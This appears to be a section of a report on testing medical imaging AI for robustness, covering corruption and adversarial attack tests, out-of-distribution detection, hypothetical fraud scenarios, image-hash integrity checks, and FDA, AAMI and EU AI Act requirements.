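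None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors, so the AUROCs don't measure how well a current OOD detector would perform against an attacker trying to evade it.

A good detector also leaves the model itself as fragile as before, so testers should score the two together. They could run both on clean, corrupted and attacked images and count the silent failures, where the model is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. If a model misreads 40% of badly blurred scans and the detector flags nine in ten of those errors, 4% of the blurred scans are silent failures. Testers would also have to report false alarms, since a detector that flags every image has no silent failures.

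### When one test could replace another

Laugros and colleagues, for example, dropped several tests. They trained a separate network on each of three kinds of noise. Each network also resisted the other two kinds, scoring at least 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 for an ordinary network, so they kept only Gaussian noise. They did the same with four kinds of blur. They also removed JPEG compression and rounding of pixel values, because an ordinary network already scored above 0.97 on both.

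One reason that could justify dropping a larger test is that nearly every candidate gets the same result, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. White-box PGD comes close to this for models with ordinary training, which mostly score near zero at common perturbation budgets. A developer comparing ten such models would learn little from attacking all of them, although the result would still show that the chosen model is fragile.

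The other reason is that passing one test reliably implies passing another. This holds by definition for a model with a mathematical guarantee, because the guarantee also covers noise within the budget. Without a guarantee, the evidence is still fairly strong for mild noise. In the *PRBench* study by Zhang and colleagues, models trained with each of the six forms of adversarial training kept more than 99% of their correct answers under noise of up to 0.03. A developer could reasonably skip that noise test for a model that had passed a thorough attack test. Skipping tests of contrast, brightness or strong blur would not be safe, given how adversarial training affected performance under contrast changes on photographs.

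Nothing in these results supports the reverse substitution, since training with uniform noise left robust accuracy near zero.

Developers could justify skipping the corruption test after a good attack result only if many models had passed the attack test and almost none of them had then failed on corruptions. Even if 59 independent models passed the attack test and none failed the corruption test, about 5% of models that pass the first could still fail the second, by the formula used earlier for noise tests. The models should include different designs, and testers should analyse those with and without adversarial training separately. Adversarial training tends to raise scores on both attacks and noise, so mixing the two groups could produce a high correlation even if attack scores didn't predict noise scores within either group.

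An out-of-distribution detection test would be harder to replace, because it measures whether the system can withhold a prediction. A developer could drop the test only if another safeguard, such as a reliable check of the file header, kept all invalid images from reaching the model, and the model remained accurate on the other unfamiliar images.

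## Whether attack testing should be required before clinical use

Developers can choose which tests to run unless a regulator makes one compulsory, and the attack test is the most disputed candidate. Hospitals routinely produce noisy scans and replace scanners, but an adversarial example exists only if somebody makes one. A regulator would therefore have reason to require the attack test only if attacks are likely or if the test exposes faults that matter even when nobody attacks.

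### Who would attack a medical image?

Finlayson and colleagues, whose attacks reduced the accuracy of three medical classifiers to zero, argued that people would carry out such attacks for money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Payment often depends on the diagnosis codes that a doctor or hospital submits. Some doctors and hospitals choose the codes that pay the most, a practice called upcoding, and insurers spend millions of dollars trying to catch them. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start asking for an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying, which would let anyone who could control the algorithm's answer control the payment.

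The three main scenarios are all hypothetical. In the first, an insurer uses a model to check skin photographs before it pays for surgery. A dishonest dermatologist, who is paid for each procedure, alters photographs of borderline lesions so that the model always supports an operation. This kind of fraud is realistic. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, although that case did not involve an attack on a model.

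The second scenario is a drug trial in which a model measures tumours on chest CT scans. The company running the trial alters the scans so that its drug appears to work. By one estimate, the median cancer drug brought in as much as $1.67 billion within four years of approval, so the incentive is large. The company could publish the altered scans, because they would look normal.

In the third, an insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic eye disease. The insurer can't change the rule, so it alters mildly positive images until the model finds no disease.

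Finlayson and colleagues also thought medicine was technically easy to attack. Many medical models start from the same few pretrained networks, which helps an attacker build a substitute model. Experts often disagree about borderline images, so a wrong answer from the model may not look suspicious. Hospitals are slow to update software, so a weakness discovered after installation could last for years. In 2013 most hospitals still used a disease-coding system from 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990.

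Their argument that standardised images make attacks easier is weaker. An attack on a road sign has to work from many angles and in changing light, while radiographers take chest X-rays in a fixed position with a planned exposure. But PGD alters the stored file after the image has been taken, so standardisation helps it little. Standardisation matters more for a physical attack, such as a patterned patch stuck to a camera lens.

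### What an attacker would need

To use PGD, an attacker needs access to a particular image after the scanner creates it and before the model reads it. The attacker also needs the model's weights, a close substitute for the model, or a way to query it repeatedly. The image's file format must also preserve very small changes. Few outsiders can meet all of these conditions. A hospital employee might have access to the images, but usually has easier ways to cheat. Upcoding requires no knowledge of machine learning, and someone who can edit an image may also be able to edit the report or swap in a scan from a patient who has the disease.

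Finlayson and colleagues anticipated the last of these objections. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with earlier ones from the same patient and search for images already submitted. Those checks would catch many swaps but not an adversarial example, which keeps the patient's own anatomy. This is a good answer if insurers run the checks, but if they don't, swapping images remains easier than altering pixels. Altering pixels becomes attractive mainly after other controls have made simpler frauds difficult.

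In ordinary care, the doctor who looks at the image also makes an attack harder. If the alteration is too faint to affect the doctor's diagnosis, a radiologist who reads the scan independently should still get it right and may notice that the model disagrees. The three scenarios lack this protection because the dermatologist is the attacker, the drug company controls the scans, and the insurer could alter its own copy after the doctor has finished with the original. Software that diagnoses without a doctor, which US regulators first allowed in April 2018, also lacks it.

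Finlayson and colleagues document no real attack of this kind on a clinical imaging model, and the regulatory documents discussed below list types of threat, not incidents. The argument for a security requirement therefore depends on attackers' motive and opportunity. Even if no cases were known, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack leaves a normal-looking image and a plausible diagnosis.

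### Would a radiologist notice?

In 2021, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested a model and human readers in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, published in *Nature Communications*. They used a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that is trained to detect its fakes, to add or remove signs of cancer on mammograms. The altered images fooled a breast cancer model in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists tried to pick out the altered images, and their success rates ranged from 29% to 71%.

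The model is several years old, so the 69.1% indicates little about current systems. The human result should stay relevant for longer. Even specialists who were looking for tampering missed many altered images, and radiologists don't normally check for it.

Unlike FGSM and PGD, this attack changed the visible signs of disease, so a radiologist who believed the image could make the same mistake as the model. A change of one or two grey levels is harder to notice but leaves those signs in place. Likewise, the clinician who checked the text-guided attacks on chest X-rays rarely changed an interpretation. Doctors who are bad at detecting tampering can therefore still protect patients from a small attack if they read the image before seeing the model's answer or are willing to overrule it.

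### Checking that nobody has changed the image

A hospital can guard against image tampering without making the model more robust. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that scanners store a hash of each image when they create it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different string. The diagnostic software would recalculate the hash before analyzing the image and reject the image if the two hashes differed.

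Unlike adversarial training, a hash check catches any change to the image file, including a swapped scan or a fake tumour, and doesn't lower the model's accuracy on ordinary images. The stored hash must be out of the attacker's reach, or the attacker could replace it along with the image. Hospitals also resize, compress and convert images for legitimate reasons. Each step changes the hash, so the system has to record a new one after every approved change.

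Hashing can't help if the change happens before the file is created. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an eye doctor who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens. The photograph would still have a valid hash. They also propose sending raw images to an independent organisation for analysis, which would take control away from both the doctor and the insurer. They compare this to the federal rules for clinical laboratories, but acknowledge that adopting such a standard across a whole health system would be an immense challenge.

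### Security tests and diagnostic tests

An attack test can assess security by showing whether a plausible attacker could cause harm. It can also reveal a weakness in the model by showing whether faint patterns can outweigh the visible anatomy. Reports often use the same figure for both purposes, but they require different tests.

A security test should copy the attacker's situation. If a hospital employee can alter files but can't see the model's weights, the tester should work under the same limits, save the altered image in the hospital's format, and leave the integrity checks and the doctor in place. The test should measure how often a wrong diagnosis gets through the whole system. A model with 0% accuracy under white-box PGD might still be part of a secure system if nobody can alter its images unnoticed.

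An attack test meant to find any weakness in a model should give the tester every advantage, including access to the weights. Hashing is irrelevant to such a test because it doesn't change which patterns the model relies on.

Finding a model's weaknesses is a good reason for developers to run attacks, but a weaker basis for a legal requirement. A regulator would want evidence that models with better attack scores make fewer mistakes on patients, and there is little such evidence. In the experiments described earlier, adversarial training usually helped with simulated corruptions but did not improve results on X-rays from outside sources, and the models that did best on clean or corrupted images often did not do best under attack.

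### What the FDA asks for

The main US document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for companies on what to submit when they seek permission to sell an AI device. It is not binding, and the FDA says that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required. The draft's sections on validation, monitoring and cybersecurity don't name FGSM, PGD, noise tests or out-of-distribution detection, but they include requests for something close to each.

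| Kind of test | Closest request in the FDA draft | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and artefacts | Assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", where the risk justifies it | Which changes to test, and how severe |
| FGSM and PGD | Explain why the cybersecurity tests suit the model's risks, with fuzz and penetration testing as a minimum | Whether to run a gradient-based attack |
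| OOD detection | Describe any quality-control algorithm for input images | Whether to have one |
| Real images from different sources | Report results by clinical site and by equipment, among other subgroups | Whether each subgroup is large enough for a firm conclusion, unless the company makes a claim about it |

The draft also has no common pass mark. The FDA asks companies to set their own success criteria before a study begins and to justify them clinically.

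The two minimum security tests, fuzz testing and penetration testing, would not necessarily reveal an adversarial weakness. Fuzz testing sends the software malformed input, such as a file with missing data or impossible dimensions, to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. An adversarial example is a valid file containing an ordinary-looking image, so a fuzz test is unlikely to produce one. In penetration testing, security experts try to break into the system. They could include an attack on the model, but a test of only passwords, networks and software would still usually count as penetration testing.

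The FDA's list of AI threats does include "model evasion", in which an attacker crafts or modifies inputs so that the model misclassifies them. It suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns as possible defences. It also warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and asks companies to explain how they handle the trade-off. The input checks may catch a crude attack, but an X-ray altered by one grey level still has the right size, format and brightness range. The FDA mentions cryptographic hashes as a defence against tampering with training data, but they would also help protect the images that a finished model reads, as Finlayson and colleagues argued.

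The FDA recommends that companies look for changes in patients, disease rates and input images after a device is sold, and plan how to respond. But it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in applications that use the 510(k) route, where a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through this route.

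The draft dates from January 2025. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency would publish if it had the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing it had become one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. The final text could be more or less specific about attack tests than the draft.

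The law already imposes some cybersecurity duties on makers of "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, these companies must have processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". The FDA presents its advice on AI threats as a way to meet this duty. A reviewer could therefore ask a company how it dealt with model evasion, even though no rule prescribes a particular test.

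### The AAMI report

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US body that writes standards for medical equipment, gives more detailed advice in *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515, 2025), which covers threats from data collection through to maintenance. The consensus report supplements AAMI's general standard for security risk management, according to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*.

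In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells writes that CR515 describes 15 types of threat, including adversarial evasion, poisoned training data, tampering with a model's output, and compromised software libraries. The firm presents the report as a guide to identifying which threats apply to a device, how they could harm patients, and how to reduce them. Neither the firm's summary nor ANSI's mentions a specific attack algorithm, a perturbation budget, or a minimum score.

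The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards in an update that took effect on 19 February 2026, according to Arnett. AAMI (2026) announced the addition in March. Recognition gives companies an accepted document to cite but does not make a standard compulsory. Hospitals can ask a vendor whether it followed CR515.

FDA reviewers already seem to be asking more about the cybersecurity of AI devices. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, has noticed a "dramatic increase" in questions specific to these devices, including products that don't connect to the internet and have only a USB port. This is the firm's impression rather than a count. Its examples are questions about data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers are asking for PGD results.

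### The EU's AI Act

European law goes further than the American draft because it is binding and mentions adversarial examples directly. Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must resist attempts by outsiders to change their output. Where appropriate, this must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which the article calls "adversarial examples or model evasion".

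A company could meet that duty in several ways, because Article 15 covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control such attacks. Hashing might count as prevention and a detector as detection. The article does not name FGSM, PGD, noise tests or out-of-distribution detection, and it sets no pass mark. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the company tested the system, but the company still chooses how to measure it.

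These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, moved the start date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament gives the same new date for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, and says the delay is meant to allow time for the necessary standards. Those standards could specify the methods that Article 15 leaves open.

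Some industries are exempt from most of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended law, lists only a few articles that apply to products in one part of the Act's annex, and Article 15 isn't among them. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, written after negotiators reached a provisional deal, machinery was fully exempted from direct application of the Act but medical devices were not. Makers of imaging software will therefore probably have to follow both the AI Act and the EU's device law.

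### What researchers have to report

CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI are checklists for research papers on medical imaging, prediction models and diagnostic accuracy, respectively. They list what researchers should describe, so they can't set a standard that a product must meet. CLAIM includes an item on robustness or sensitivity analysis, which a researcher can satisfy without running an attack. TRIPOD+AI includes an item on how users of a model should handle poor-quality or missing input, which is closer to corruption testing and OOD detection than to attack testing.

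FUTURE-AI is an international set of recommendations for trustworthy medical AI, and robustness is one of its six principles. The recommendations have no legal force of their own. The FDA draft refers companies to three other guidelines: SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, CONSORT-AI for trial reports and DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation.

A paper can follow such a checklist and still omit details needed to interpret its attack result, such as the pixel scale or the number of steps.

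### The case for a requirement

The best argument for requiring attack tests is that buyers can't run white-box tests themselves, because companies usually keep the weights private. A hospital can measure a model's accuracy on its own scans, but it can't tell how well the model would withstand an attacker who had obtained the weights unless the developer tests this and publishes the result.

Attack testing also takes little computing time. Running PGD on 1,000 images, with 100 steps and 20 restarts each, takes 2 million gradient calculations. A processor that handled 100 per second would finish in less than six hours. A serious test of a defended model takes longer, because an expert has to design attacks for that defence, but it still costs little compared with a clinical study.

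If hospitals take years to replace software, it is best to find weaknesses before they install it. The more decisions a system makes without a doctor, the less a hospital can depend on someone noticing a wrong answer.

### The case against

A required score could reward models that only appear robust. If the rule were "at least 50% accuracy under 20-step PGD", a company could pass by masking the model's gradients, perhaps without meaning to. Athalye and colleagues found masked gradients in most of the published defences they examined, although the designers had been trying to make the models robust. A regulator could require stronger attacks, but it would have to keep updating the rule as attacks improved.

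An honest pass could harm patients as well, because a pass mark would push developers towards adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the defence loses L points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains G points on attacked ones, it increases overall accuracy only when the share of attacked images is greater than

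L / (L + G).

In Neethunath and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, ConvNeXt, the most successful network, lost 5.4 points on clean images after adversarial training and gained 63.4 under PGD. The gain would equal the loss if about 8% of images were attacked (5.4/68.8). For MobileNetV2, which lost 15 points and gained 19.6, this break-even share is 43%. Even 8% seems implausible in an ordinary clinic. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker would pick the cases where an error benefited them most, so the real break-even share could be lower, but it would have to be far lower to justify the loss for most hospitals.

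This objection applies to requiring a minimum score, not to requiring that the test be run and the result published. A model with 0% robust accuracy could still go on sale, with instructions for hospitals to verify image integrity and not to use the model for automatic payment decisions. A smaller problem with disclosure is that many buyers would not know how to interpret the 0%.

A rule requiring attack testing in the application for market approval would also miss products that don't need to apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that exempting several types of AI radiology device from the 510(k) application had been under consideration.

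On present evidence, requiring all models to reach a minimum score on attack tests would probably do more harm than good. Requiring disclosure of the test results is easier to defend, especially for software that acts without a doctor or decides who gets paid. For such software, verifying image integrity from the scanner to the model would probably prevent more fraud than any robustness score, because it also catches swapped and edited images.

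### Evidence that would decide it

An audit could measure how often people alter images. Insurers and hospitals would compare the scanner's original with the copy the model read, and investigate any difference that routine processing couldn't explain. If they found no unexplained changes in 3,000 randomly chosen images, the rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the formula used earlier for noise tests. The sample should come from cases where the model's answer affected a payment or a trial result, since fraud would be concentrated there. The audit would not detect a patch on a lens, because the patch would appear in both the original and the copy.

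Security testers could also find out whether altering pixels is ever the easiest way to commit fraud. A hospital would give them an ordinary staff account and a goal, such as getting an insurer to approve an unnecessary operation, and let them choose the method. If they always succeeded faster by changing a code or swapping a scan, attack tests on the model would be a low priority. The security case for requiring those tests would be much stronger if altered pixels still got through after checks on codes and identities had stopped the other methods.

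Researchers could test how well doctors protect patients from a model's errors by showing radiologists slightly altered scans together with the model's wrong answers. The FDA already regards reader studies, which compare doctors working with and without the software, as the usual main evidence for AI that assists with image-based decisions. Adding some attacked images to these studies would show how often readers accept the model's wrong answers.

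Researchers could test the diagnostic argument by adding robust accuracy to the multi-hospital experiment proposed earlier for corruption scores. They would check whether robust accuracy predicts errors at new hospitals better than clean accuracy and corruption scores do. If it does, regulators would have a reason to require attack tests even if no one ever attacks a hospital.
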